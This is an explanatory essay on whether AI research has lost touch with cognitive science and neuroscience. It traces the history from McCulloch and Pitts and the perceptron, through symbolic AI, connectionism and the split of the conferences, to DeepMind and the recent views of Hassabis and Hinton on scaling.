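# Has AI research lost touch with cognitive science and neuroscience?

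## What does it mean to say that AI has lost touch with the study of minds and brains?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of machines that do things people and animals do with their minds, such as recognising a face or planning a route. Neuroscience is the study of the nervous system's cells, the connections between them and the behaviour they produce. Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychology, linguistics, AI, philosophy, anthropology and neuroscience. By this definition, AI is part of cognitive science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science* (1996) dates the field's intellectual beginnings to the mid-1950s, when researchers in several disciplines began to explain thinking in terms of representations and computations. The complaint of recent years is that AI has become detached from the rest of the field.

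Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra's neuroscience centre, made a current version of the complaint in *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), an essay in the online neuroscience magazine The Transmitter. He wrote that many of AI's founding ideas were attempts to borrow from the brain. Engineers then made building intelligent machines a discipline of its own. The neural network is still the dominant design, but Duarte thinks its resemblance to a brain is now mostly conceptual, and that AI's recent achievements "owe neuroscience surprisingly little" in their machinery and operating principles. He thinks AI could still learn from the brain, because it is the only known system with intelligence in the full, general sense, and no artificial system yet matches its efficiency and flexibility.

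### The machinery in question

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, which represents the strength of one connection, then adds up the results and outputs a number that depends on the total. For example, if the inputs are 3 and 2 and the weights are 0.5 and −1, the total is −0.5. Under a common rule that replaces negative totals with zero, the neuron outputs zero. A large network has billions of weights.

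A program sets the weights during training. It runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Backpropagation calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, so that the program can adjust that connection's weight. The architecture is the number of neurons, their arrangement in layers, and the connections between them.

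The idea that a network stores what it learns in the strengths of its connections came from neuroscience. Articles on opposite sides of the dispute acknowledge this founding debt. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, in The Transmitter, argues for letting the two fields go their separate ways, while *NeuroAI*, also in The Transmitter, argues that neuroscience still drives AI forward. They disagree about what engineers have added since. Shimon Ullman, writing in *Science*, called deep networks (those with many layers) "a highly reductionist approach to model cortical circuitry". These networks have units and connections but lack most of what a biologist would see in a slice of cortex.

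People choose a network's architecture, training method and training data. A finding about the brain can shape a design only through choices like these. If a trained network's weights turn out to do something brain-like that none of those choices was meant to produce, nobody borrowed that feature from research on the brain.

### Problem, procedure and mechanism

How much a machine resembles a brain depends on the level at which one compares them. The standard account of these levels comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who explained it with the example of a supermarket cash register (Marr, 1982).

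The top level describes the problem, meaning what the device does and why that is the right thing for it to do. A cash register, for example, adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not change the total, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. These rules define addition, so a person could work out what the machine has to compute without opening it.

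The procedure is the level below the problem, and it needs a way of writing numbers and a series of steps. Cash registers usually use decimal digits, add the rightmost ones first and carry. The physical mechanism is the lowest level. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register's transistors. Marr also mentions a machine that never loses at noughts and crosses, built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set.

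Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". In 1976 Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had counted four levels and called them "nearly independent". The loose coupling still matters for AI, because a procedure that suits a brain may run badly on a conventional computer. Marr pointed out that a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, because biological wires take few resources and grow in three dimensions, while a conventional computer has roughly as many connections as logic gates. An engineer can therefore take a problem, and perhaps a procedure, from the study of minds and still have good reason to ignore the mechanism.

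Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues at DeepMind, the London AI company, wrote in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that they wanted the brain's algorithms, architectures, functions and representations, which they matched to Marr's top two levels. They left the physical detail to efforts such as the Blue Brain Project, which tried to copy neural circuits closely. They called biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement". If DeepMind's systems have little in common with real nerve cells, that is more or less what the company intended.

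Marr's levels also help to explain how the fields could drift apart without anyone intending it. *Crossing the Cleft* (Chance, Aimone and colleagues, 2020) turns them into three questions about a circuit: what is it, how does it work, and what does it do? Funders of neuroscience want targets for therapies, which pulls the field towards "what is it?", while AI researchers have to show better performance on some task, which pulls them towards "what does it do?". If a neuroscientist discovers a new type of interneuron (a cell that links other nerve cells within a circuit), an AI engineer cannot readily use the finding until somebody works out what the cell does.

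### Three claims in one complaint

People who say that AI has lost touch with the study of minds and brains may mean any of these:

- Contact between the fields has declined.
- AI's recent progress did not depend on such contact.
- AI is worse off for the lack of it.

They often assert all three together, but none follows from the one before, and there are serious researchers who accept some and reject others.

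Hassabis and colleagues accepted the decline and attributed it to the growing complexity of both subjects and to firmer boundaries between disciplines. But they argued that recent progress was not independent of neuroscience, because many new methods had drawn on it, sometimes without acknowledgement. Duarte, by contrast, thinks the new methods owe little to neuroscience, yet he found in his own analysis of citations that the connection between the fields is "real and gaining momentum".

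The Transmitter's case for separate ways accepts both the decline and the independence and treats neither as harmful. It argues that digital computers allow a far richer range of mathematical operations than circuits of neurons do, so engineers have options that evolution lacked, and we should expect the gap between the fields to widen. On this view, AI may from now on have more to offer neuroscience than neuroscience has to offer AI.

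Too little contact with the study of minds and brains could harm AI even if that contact never declined. *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024) reviews the favourite examples of brain-inspired AI and concludes that the inspiration was loose and that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. If so, there was never much of a golden age to decline from, but AI could still have been missing something useful all along. Harm is also possible whether or not recent progress was independent of neuroscience. If progress did depend on it, a fall in contact now would be more worrying, because it would threaten future progress.

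The claims need different evidence. Counts of citations and careers help show whether contact has declined. Testing whether progress depended on contact requires studying the history of individual designs. The claim that losing contact did harm is the hardest to check, because it compares the AI that exists with one that nobody built. The success of a method that ignores the brain shows that knowledge of the brain was not necessary for that success, but a better or more efficient method may have been possible.

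Harm also depends on what a researcher is trying to achieve. Momennejad (2022), in *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI*, separated three goals that researchers tend to conflate: making machines that behave as humans do, making models that are plausible as accounts of the brain, and solving engineering problems. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. Her clearest example is superhuman chess programs, which succeed as engineering but do not play human-like sequences of moves and have contributed nothing to research on the brain. Ignoring psychology harms a researcher who wants a faithful model of human thought, but it may not harm an engineer who wants to win at chess, and Momennejad does not ask every AI researcher to care about psychology.

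Momennejad thinks neuroscience influences AI less often than it used to, which she connects with the fashion for ever-larger models and with corporate incentives. The word NeuroAI covers both the use of neural networks to model the brain and the use of findings about the brain to improve AI. Only the second would be a remedy, in her view, and there can be a lot of the first with hardly any of the second. Neuroscientists who test an off-the-shelf network as a hypothesis about the cortex, or use one to analyse their recordings, are borrowing from AI. She also thinks a network isn't a plausible model of the brain just because the brain inspired its predecessors in the 1940s or 1980s.

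### What counts as influence

Even researchers who agree about how a system works can disagree about whom to credit. One example is the transformer, the architecture introduced in 2017 that underlies today's large language models. Chance and colleagues include it in a short list of advances "based upon descriptions or theories of brain function". In the Transmitter essay on separate ways, it is the main example of a powerful design that is very unlike a brain. Both judgements can be right only if "based upon" is read rather loosely, so some terms need defining.

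Derivation is influence in which a specific finding about brains or behaviour determined a design choice, so that a different finding would have led to a different design. It is the strongest kind of influence, and the kind most people imagine when they hear that a system is "based on the brain".

In loose inspiration, a finding suggested a direction but not the design. Gershman grants that most borrowing has to be of this sort, since copying every biological detail is infeasible and probably misguided. But he worries that the notion then becomes vacuous, because almost anything can count as inspired by the brain if any resemblance, however faint, is enough. Researchers also have to decide which details to carry over, and they cannot tell from recordings of nerve cells alone which ones matter. Gershman argues that a researcher needs a computational theory before looking at the data, and that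 in neuroscience such theories have often come from outside biology. Statistical mechanics, a branch of physics, supplied an influential model of memory, and information theory came from communications engineering, so an engineer who borrows a "principle of the brain" may be borrowing an idea that began in engineering.

Convergence is a resemblance between an AI method and the mind or brain that somebody noticed after the method was built. The resemblance played no part in the method's invention, but it can still be useful. Gershman treats it as a clue that an algorithm is on the right track, at least for anyone who wants human-like intelligence. Hassabis and colleagues go further and count this kind of confirmation among the main benefits of neuroscience to AI, because it can help a laboratory decide which disappointing method deserves more effort. Neuroscience would then have a real influence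 on the later decision to persevere.

Borrowed vocabulary is often mistaken for influence, but it is a weaker link. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) observes that AI takes many of its words from human thought. "Attention" is probably the most misleading of them. In a transformer, attention is a calculation that weights each earlier item by its relevance to the current one. Cognitive neuroscientists generally use the word to mean selectively focusing mental processing, in a way that depends on expectation or will. The shared name is evidence that someone saw an analogy, but it is very poor evidence of where the calculation came from.

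People who move between the fields are the other weak form of contact between them. David Sussillo, interviewed in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (Sussillo, 2026), is a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while holding a post at Stanford. Blake Richards is a listed speaker at AAAI's *2nd International Workshop on Neuro for AI & AI for Neuro*, planned for February 2027 as part of a large AI conference. He took a first degree in cognitive science and AI and a doctorate in neuroscience, and now manages researchers at Google and teaches at McGill University. The four researchers who wrote the DeepMind paper all had university posts in neuroscience or psychology as well. These careers count against the claim that contact has vanished, but they do not show that any ideas passed between the fields, because a company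 may hire a neuroscientist for skill with mathematics and large datasets rather than for knowledge of the brain.

### Four tests

To place a particular design among these kinds of influence, one can put four questions to it:

1. Did the designers know of the finding?
2. Did the finding determine a choice they made?
3. Does the finished design keep the biological detail?
4. Does performance fall when someone removes that detail?

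Papers, citations and recollections can settle the questions about the designers, but the question about performance needs an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system to see how much it contributed. These questions can have different answers. A method that nobody took from biology may still contain a detail found in brains, which makes it a case of convergence. A design with a well-documented biological origin may work better because it abandoned the biology. Gershman argues, for example, that image-recognition networks gained a great deal from an assumption that contradicted the recordings that inspired them.

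These questions can be applied to dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of artificial neurons for each example to discourage the network from depending too heavily on any few of them. According to Hassabis and colleagues, the technique was motivated by the randomness with which real neurons fire, so its designers did know of a relevant finding. But it is doubtful that the finding determined their choice. The Transmitter essay on separate ways matches dropout to a different piece of biology, the failure of synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) to transmit. If informed people cannot agree on which fact about the brain inspired a technique, it is hard to believe that one fact dictated it.

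Dropout only partly matches the biology, since real neurons are noisy all the time and dropout normally operates only during training. If a network does worse without dropout, that shows dropout is useful, but not that its similarity to neurons is. To test that, an experimenter would have to compare noise modelled closely on the brain's with some other random way of switching units off. Without such a comparison, dropout can at most be called loosely inspired by the brain.

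## How closely were the fields joined before 1980?

The artificial neuron dates from *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), in which Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a young mathematician, tried to work out what a network of nerve cells could compute. A nerve cell either fires or stays silent, much as a statement is either true or false, so they treated each firing as a statement and described whole networks in symbolic logic.

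A McCulloch-Pitts neuron fires if the number of its excitatory inputs that fired one time step earlier reaches a threshold and none of its inhibitory inputs fired. A neuron with two excitatory inputs and a threshold of two fires only if both inputs fired, so it computes the logical operation AND. With a threshold of one it would compute OR, and an inhibitory input provides NOT. By wiring such units together, McCulloch and Pitts could build a network for almost any statement about which inputs had fired and when.

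McCulloch and Pitts tried the method on an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for only a moment. In their network, a "heat" neuron fires if the cold receptor was active three steps earlier but silent two steps earlier. They pointed out that other networks would produce the same illusion, so we cannot tell from the illusion which one people have.

The theory used very little biology. McCulloch and Pitts assumed fixed thresholds and fixed connections, although they knew that a real neuron's threshold varies and that learning changes the nervous system. They proved that a fixed network with loops could replace one that learns, but neither regarded this equivalence as "a factual explanation". Their paper opens with physiological measurements, such as the delay of more than half a millisecond at a synapse, yet its three references are all to works of logic. All-or-none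 firing determined the design, so this is a case of derivation, but they set aside most other facts about nerve cells.

Two years later, von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945) applied the idea to computer design. The EDVAC was an early plan for a computer that would store its instructions in memory. According to a history in *Communications of the ACM*, von Neumann cited only McCulloch and Pitts's paper. He compared the machine's input and output to sensory and motor neurons. He also used simplified neurons as a notation, which let him describe the machine's logic without specifying particular components.

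Neuroscience gave von Neumann a useful way to describe the computer, but he designed it mainly around engineering constraints. According to the history in The Transmitter, he devoted an entire chapter to whether the machine was sufficiently brain-like, but most of that chapter concerns relays, vacuum tubes and clocks. He chose vacuum tubes for their speed, since they react in about a microsecond and a synapse takes about a millisecond. He argued for binary arithmetic because tubes work best with two states, and then remarked that neurons supported the same choice. He also wanted the machine to avoid doing two operations at once if that would need many more parts, whereas a brain has enormous numbers of cells working simultaneously.

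### Networks that learned

The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb gave the best-known early account of how connections might change. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), he proposed that if one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection from the first to the second grows stronger. Later researchers wrote this as a formula in which the change in a connection's weight equals a small constant times the activity of the first cell times the activity of the second. McCulloch and Pitts had already sketched something similar, in which an ineffective nerve ending becomes a working synapse if it is active when the next cell fires.

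Hebb's rule, the most influential idea that AI researchers took from the study of the brain, was still a psychologist's hypothesis when they adopted it. Physiologists did not publish a convincing demonstration of long-lasting strengthening at synapses until 1973.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, turned the guess into a system he could analyse and simulate, called the perceptron. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a "retina" of light-sensitive points that send signals through largely random connections to association units, which in turn drive response units. Rosenblatt acknowledged Hebb as an inspiration but complained that Hebb had never produced a model that could predict behaviour.

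One experimental finding did shape the perceptron project. Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, recalled that he first wanted to explain the work of Karl Lashley, who found that a rat's memory of a maze depended more on how much of its cortex he removed than on which part. A perceptron has the same property, since removing some of its association units weakens all its memories a little but erases none. If Lashley had found each memory in its own small patch of cortex, Rosenblatt would presumably have designed a different model.

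He was less faithful to biology elsewhere. In 1958 he considered two rules for the feedback from response units. He judged one more anatomically plausible but mostly used the other because it made the mathematics easier.

The learning rule also moved away from Hebb. In the 1958 paper, association units gained strength by being active. Today's textbook rule instead changes the weights only when the output is wrong. Suppose three association units have weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.3, and a picture activates the first two. Their weights add up to −0.5, so the response unit outputs −1. If the right answer was +1, the rule adds 1 to the weight of each active unit, making the weights 1.5, 0 and 0.3. The same picture now gives a total of 1.5 and the correct output. If the unit outputs +1 when the right answer is −1, the rule subtracts 1 from each active unit's weight.

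Rosenblatt and his collaborators proved that this procedure works whenever the task is within the perceptron's capacity, and Novikoff (1963) gave a particularly short proof in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*. The proof uses an ideal set of weights that classifies every example correctly. Each correction moves the perceptron's weights at least some minimum distance in the ideal direction, so after *n* corrections the sum of the squared weights must be at least roughly proportional to *n*². But because corrections only follow mistakes, each one can add only a limited amount to that sum, so it grows no faster than *n*. Since *n*² eventually overtakes any multiple of *n*, the corrections must stop.

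This guarantee comes from geometry, and it requires a teacher who knows the right answers. Hebb's hypothesis contains no such teacher. Even so, Rosenblatt insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". The press coverage, which included an Oklahoma newspaper's headline about a Frankenstein monster, dismayed him.

### Programs as theories of thinking

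Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon started from human reasoning and left out neurons. Their Logic Theorist, running by 1956, proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, one of the three books that McCulloch and Pitts had cited. Trying every proof would have taken too long, so the program relied on rules of thumb, such as working backwards from the theorem.

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) presented the program as a psychological theory. It predicted which problems a person who reasoned as the program did would solve, and how long each would take relative to the others. A psychologist could check those predictions without knowing anything about the brain.

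Their next program, the General Problem Solver, used means-ends analysis. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If something blocked the action, removing the obstacle became a new goal.

In a simple puzzle, two discs sit on the left of three pegs, the small one on top of the large one. The aim is to move both to the right peg, one at a time, without ever putting the large disc on the small one. The main difference between the start and the goal is that the large disc is on the wrong peg. Moving it would remove that difference, but the small disc is in the way, so the program sets a subgoal of clearing the small disc and moves it to the middle peg. The large disc can now go to the right peg. The only remaining difference is the small disc's position, which one more move corrects.

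To find out whether people think like this, Newell and Simon asked students to talk aloud while they solved logic puzzles, then compared the transcripts with the program's steps. The encyclopedia article *Newell, Allen* describes a similar earlier project in which Newell and several psychologists simulated an air-defence station and analysed recordings of its crew's telephone calls.

The transcripts directly affected the program's design. Newell and Simon tried to exclude processes that people cannot perform, such as very rapid arithmetic, and they changed the program when it behaved differently from a person. Their program was derived from psychology more strongly than the perceptron was from physiology. But Rosenblatt had objected that psychologists could rescue almost any theory of learning by adjusting its parameters, and the same objection applies to a program that its designers revise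 to match a transcript, until it predicts the behaviour of someone new.

By 1971 AI and psychology were each drawing on the other. Waterman and Newell, who worked across the psychology and computer science departments at Carnegie Mellon University, were trying to automate the analysis of such transcripts, treating a psychologist's job as a problem in AI. Meanwhile David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from cells in the visual cortex, but the General Problem Solver did not depend on anything they found. In Marr's terms, Newell and Simon studied the problem and the procedure and ignored the mechanism.

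Rosenblatt thought the two approaches could be compatible. In 1962 he thought many of Newell, Shaw and Simon's results might carry over to a perceptron that could follow a sequence of steps.

### From the meetings of 1956 to models of memory

The two approaches had both been represented at a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy, a mathematician, coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1955 proposal for the workshop. The proposal set out to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves (quoted in Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2020, *Deep Learning in Science*). Its list of topics included networks of neurons, and Newell and Simon came to the workshop with the Logic Theorist.

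That September, a symposium on information theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) brought psychologists and linguists together. On one day, Newell and Simon presented the Logic Theorist, Noam Chomsky spoke about grammar, and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM reported a computer test of Hebb's theory about the brain. Rochester's group had found that Hebb's original rule did not produce the groups of cooperating cells he expected unless they added inhibition. George Miller, a psychologist who also spoke at the symposium, later dated the birth of cognitive science to that day.

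Semantic networks, which represent knowledge as concepts joined by labelled links, show how close AI and psychology became before 1980. Ross Quillian developed them in the 1960s as a computer model of human memory. For example, "canary" has a link to "bird", which has a link to "animal". The network stores "can sing" at "canary" but "has skin" at "animal", so it doesn't have to store "has skin" separately for every creature.

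Quillian and the psychologist Allan Collins turned this scheme for storing facts in a computer into a hypothesis about people. If people store facts in the same way, they should take longer to confirm that a canary has skin than that it can sing, because they have to follow more links. Collins and Quillian found this difference in an experiment they published in 1969. But later experiments found that people confirm that a dog is an animal faster than that it is a mammal, although "mammal" should be the nearer concept. Collins then helped revise the theory to account for such results by letting links differ in strength.

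### The quarrel over perceptrons

Marvin Minsky, an organiser of the Dartmouth workshop, had written his doctoral thesis on neural networks, but by 1962 Rosenblatt was calling him "the loyal opposition". In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert, his colleague at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what networks with one layer of adjustable weights can compute.

The most famous example is exclusive-or, in which a unit must fire if exactly one of its two inputs is on. A unit with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t* fires when the total weight of the inputs that are on exceeds *t*. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must not fire, so *t* cannot be negative. Each input alone must make the unit fire, so *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*. Since *t* is not negative, *a* + *b* also exceeds *t*, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

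The proof covers a unit that receives the two inputs directly. Rosenblatt's Mark I, a perceptron built as a physical machine, had association units in between. One association unit that detects both inputs together, with a sufficiently negative weight, would let the machine solve the problem. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* therefore goes too far in concluding from the proof that the Mark I could never solve it.

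Minsky and Papert's more damaging results concerned how much of a picture a single association unit must be connected to. To tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even, a perceptron needs at least one unit connected to every point. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs a unit connected to more and more points as the picture gets larger. A perceptron whose units each connect to only a small patch cannot do either task, however many units it has. Rosenblatt had already conceded in 1958 that perceptrons were poor at recognizing relations, such as picking out the object to the left of a square.

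People accept the theorems but disagree about how far they caused the later decline of neural-network research. According to The Transmitter's history, the book triggered a "neural network winter". Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, dates the defeat to the late 1960s and argues that scientific controversies never end through evidence alone, because the winners also need allies and resources. Cuts in US government funding hit almost every kind of AI, according to The Open University, so a book about perceptrons can hardly explain all the cuts. Neural-network research also lost its main advocate when Rosenblatt died in 1971.

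Minsky and Papert's theorems did not cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. They offered only their judgement that extending the work to these networks would be "sterile". Rosenblatt's 1962 book had a section on "back-propagating" error corrections through more than one layer, but his procedures differed from the later method of backpropagation, and he had no convergence theorem for them like the one for a single layer. Minsky and Papert's book probably did most harm by giving students and funders a respectable reason to leave a field that was already stuck. A few researchers stayed, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Teuvo Kohonen in Finland.

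### Cognitive science gets a name

Symbolic AI was therefore the kind of AI that joined cognitive science when the field established its journal and society. The journal *Cognitive Science* began in 1977, and Collins founded it with others, including the AI researchers Roger Schank and Eugene Charniak. The journal's original subtitle included AI, psychology and language but not neuroscience. The Cognitive Science Society held its first meeting in 1979.

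A 1978 report for the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which was funding the new field of cognitive science, included neuroscience among six disciplines that it showed as the corners of a hexagon. The report labelled each line between two disciplines with the research that already connected them. The label between computer science and neuroscience was "cybernetics", a movement to study control and communication in animals and machines. McCulloch had been one of its leaders, and its best years were the 1940s and 1950s.

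## When and why did they separate?

AI has separated from the study of minds and brains several times, and reunited with it in between. The first separation began almost as soon as cognitive science had its own society. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held its first conference in 1980, a year after the Cognitive Science Society's first meeting. Many people belonged to both groups. Allen Newell, for example, gave a paper at the society's first meeting and was AAAI's first president. But AI had begun to attract paying customers, who had little use for theories of thinking.

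Companies wanted expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, began using one in 1980 to check customers' orders. For example, if an order included a disk drive but no cable to connect it, the program would add the cable. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

The if-then format came from psychology. Newell had used sets of these rules to model human problem solving, and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the programming language in which John McDermott wrote Digital's system. But Digital had no reason to care whether its technicians reasoned the way the system did, so long as the orders were complete.

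Edward Feigenbaum's career followed the same course. His doctoral thesis, supervised by Herbert Simon, simulated how people memorise nonsense syllables. From 1965 he helped to build a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, and he became the leading advocate of expert systems. For these tasks, what chemists and technicians knew was more useful than what psychologists knew about memory, though nobody had shown that psychology was a bad source of ideas.

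### The psychologists' networks of 1986

Connectionism, the view that thought arises from many simple connected units whose connection strengths are learned, first reunited the fields. Its central text was *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), two volumes by a research group centred on the University of California, San Diego. The editors, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, were psychologists, and the second volume covered psychological and biological models. Geoffrey Hinton, another leading member of the group, had a first degree in experimental psychology. The volumes also made backpropagation famous, although the method is older.

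One of their best-known chapters is about how children learn the past tense. Children often say "came" correctly at first, later start saying "comed", and eventually return to "came". The usual explanation was that they memorise a few verbs, discover the rule "add -ed", apply it too widely and then learn the exceptions. Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. Without being given a rule, the network began to make errors like "comed" and later recovered.

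Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the errors appeared because the modellers had suddenly given the network many more regular verbs, which does not happen to children. Both sides were arguing about how children learn, not trying to develop a commercial program.

Seymour Papert, who had helped to discredit the perceptron, retold the standard history as a fairy tale in his essay *One AI or Many?*. In his version, cybernetics had two daughters, a natural one who built models of intelligence from idealised neurons and an artificial one who used computer programs. Papert thought the story's romance contributed at least a little to the excitement about connectionism.

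Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA before turning to the brain, made the best-known objection. He knew the field, having co-written a chapter for the 1986 volumes. Crick (1989), in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, accepted that the new algorithms had remarkable properties but called most of the networks "unrealistic in important respects". For example, a unit in these networks could excite some of its neighbours and inhibit others, whereas a real neuron generally does one or the other. Backpropagation was a bigger problem because it needs precise error signals to travel backwards through the network, and nerve fibres normally carry signals in one direction.

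In Marr's terms, this objection concerned the mechanism. A psychologist could answer that the networks were theories of the procedure, and an engineer could ignore the objection. But in a filmed interview, Crick called parallel distributed processing more brain-like than ordinary computing and expected ideas based on it to become more useful, though he added that nobody could be sure.

### One conference becomes several

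For a few years engineers and biologists shared a conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now NeurIPS). It grew out of small workshops about a model of memory that the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982. About 600 scientists attended the first full conference, in Denver in 1987 (Fesenmaier, *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference*).

The organisers planned for both communities. Yaser Abu-Mostafa, the founding programme chair, says in Caltech's *The first NIPS (now NeurIPS)* that he invited Carver Mead to open with the engineering side of neural networks and Terrence Sejnowski to cover the biological side. The neurobiologist James Bower had the job of reaching members of the Society for Neuroscience. The 90 papers in ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 1987* include one on a network that learned backgammon and one by Bower and Matthew Wilson on their simulation of the part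 of the cortex that handles smell.

The partnership was never very equal. Bower (2024), in a mailing-list post on the history of neural networks, half-jokingly described himself as the movement's "pet neurobiologist". At one of the meetings that led up to NIPS, he found that many people there did not know that a synapse could inhibit a neuron as well as excite it, although McCulloch and Pitts had included inhibition in their model four decades earlier. By the end of the second NIPS, he doubted that the partnership would last. The engineers were mainly interested in engineering, and the neurobiologists found most of the talks irrelevant or naive about biology.

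Bower and John Miller therefore started a meeting devoted to studying computation in nervous systems for its own sake. It was first held in San Francisco in 1992 and drew 215 people, according to the Organization for Computational Neurosciences' *mission and history*. So some neuroscientists were leaving NIPS before machine learning had entirely taken it over.

The separation came with a turn toward statistics in the 1990s, when researchers increasingly treated learning as a problem of estimating something from data, with guarantees about the likely error. A typical product was the support vector machine, which takes examples of two categories and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. This problem has a single best solution that a computer can find reliably, whereas a neural network with several layers may reach a different solution each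 time it is trained. The method's inventors did not claim that brains work this way, and people could use it without believing that they do.

NIPS was Tony Zador's main conference when he was a young neuroscientist. He recalls in *The origins of COSYNE* (The Transmitter) that by the mid-1990s it had shifted to pure machine learning, with neuroscience "increasingly treated as an afterthought". In 1996 he started a small, invitation-only workshop, which in 2004 became an open meeting called Computational and Systems Neuroscience (COSYNE), with 200 participants.

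COSYNE's founders had aims other than making neuroscience independent of AI. Zador mostly wanted theorists and experimenters in neuroscience to talk to each other. He gave experimenters more of the talks at the early workshops because he suspected that they would tolerate equations less well than theorists would tolerate jargon. Pouget said on a panel at the 2024 meeting, released as the podcast episode Brain Inspired's *BI 187* (2024), that one purpose of COSYNE was to inject "massive" amounts of machine learning into neuroscience. In his account, the Bayesian theories that occupied many neuroscientists, which treat perception as the weighing of uncertain evidence, came straight from NIPS. The statistical turn led AI to borrow less from neuroscience, but neuroscience kept borrowing from AI.

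According to Pouget, COSYNE had so little cognitive science that frustrated researchers founded another meeting, Cognitive Computational Neuroscience. He thinks this was bad for the field because it separated people who should have been arguing with each other. NIPS, since renamed NeurIPS, kept "neural" in its name but now states its purpose as the exchange of advances in AI and machine learning.

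### The complaint before deep learning

Pat Langley, the founding editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, was complaining about the drift well before today's language models. In *Intelligent Behavior in Humans and Machines* (first circulated in 2006), he argued that many of AI's key ideas about representation, problem solving and learning had come from models of human behaviour, and that this approach had since become uncommon. In 2011 he looked back on 25 years of the journal in *The Changing Science of Machine Learning*. Early contributors had studied learning during reasoning, planning and language use, but most later contributors studied classification and compared their programs' scores on standard datasets.

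In May 2011, MIT held a symposium called Brains, Minds and Machines for its 150th anniversary. Marvin Minsky asked why nobody had a robot that could go into the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant and make repairs. He thought AI had made a lot of progress in the 1960s and 1970s and then gone wrong. Patrick Winston, who had directed MIT's AI laboratory for 25 years, thought it went wrong in the 1980s. He blamed falling funds and early attempts to commercialise AI, but most of all "mechanistic balkanization", his term for the division of the field into groups that each worked on one technique and chose problems to suit it. Noam Chomsky criticised researchers who used statistics to imitate behaviour without trying to explain it.

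These critics did not agree on what AI should return to. Minsky and Chomsky wanted better theories of thought and language, and neither expected them to come from recordings of neurons. Their timing was also unlucky, because in 2012 Hinton and two of his students won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep network. It was the kind of statistical learner that Chomsky distrusted, and it descended from the networks that Minsky had criticised in 1969.

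### DeepMind and the turn to scale

The deep-learning revival was only partly the work of people trained in psychology and neuroscience, though it is often credited to them. Hinton fits that description, but Yann LeCun trained as an engineer and Yoshua Bengio as a computer scientist. DeepMind is a better example of their influence. Demis Hassabis founded it in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, just after finishing a neuroscience doctorate on memory and imagination. One of his findings was that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, also struggle to imagine new experiences.

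Kim Stachenfeld, a DeepMind researcher who trained as a neuroscientist, said on the Brain Inspired panel that the original idea of DeepMind's neuroscience team was to understand the brain in order to build AI. In their 2017 review of how neuroscience had contributed to AI, Hassabis and colleagues were describing the company's strategy as well as history. Google researchers introduced the transformer the same year.

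Hassabis changed his mind soon afterwards. In October 2023, at the tenth anniversary of MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (recorded in *CBMM10 Panel*), he said he had realised "four or five years ago" (2018 or 2019) that the most advanced systems were diverging from the brain. The reason was that scaling laws seemed to be holding. These laws describe how a model's errors fall as its builders increase its size, training data and computation.

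Before that, he said, he would have argued about how a machine could acquire abstract concepts, perhaps by acting in the real world or a simulation. The internet turned out to offer another way. He compared it to the coal and oil of the Industrial Revolution, a store of fuel that happened to be available and spared engineers a much harder problem. He still saw room for ideas from neuroscience, especially about memory, but thought their influence had perhaps peaked. He now wanted neuroscientists to use their skill at analysing complicated systems to help AI companies understand their own models.

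Hinton went further at the same event. He said he had believed for fifty years that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, and that he no longer really did. He had been thinking that spring about how to make computers use less energy, and had come to suspect that digital networks are a better form of intelligence than ours, but one that could not have evolved because it needs so much power. He argued that many identical copies of a digital model can run at once and pool what they learn. He made the same argument in a lecture in Shanghai in July 2025, contrasting this sharing with how little information people can pass on in a sentence.

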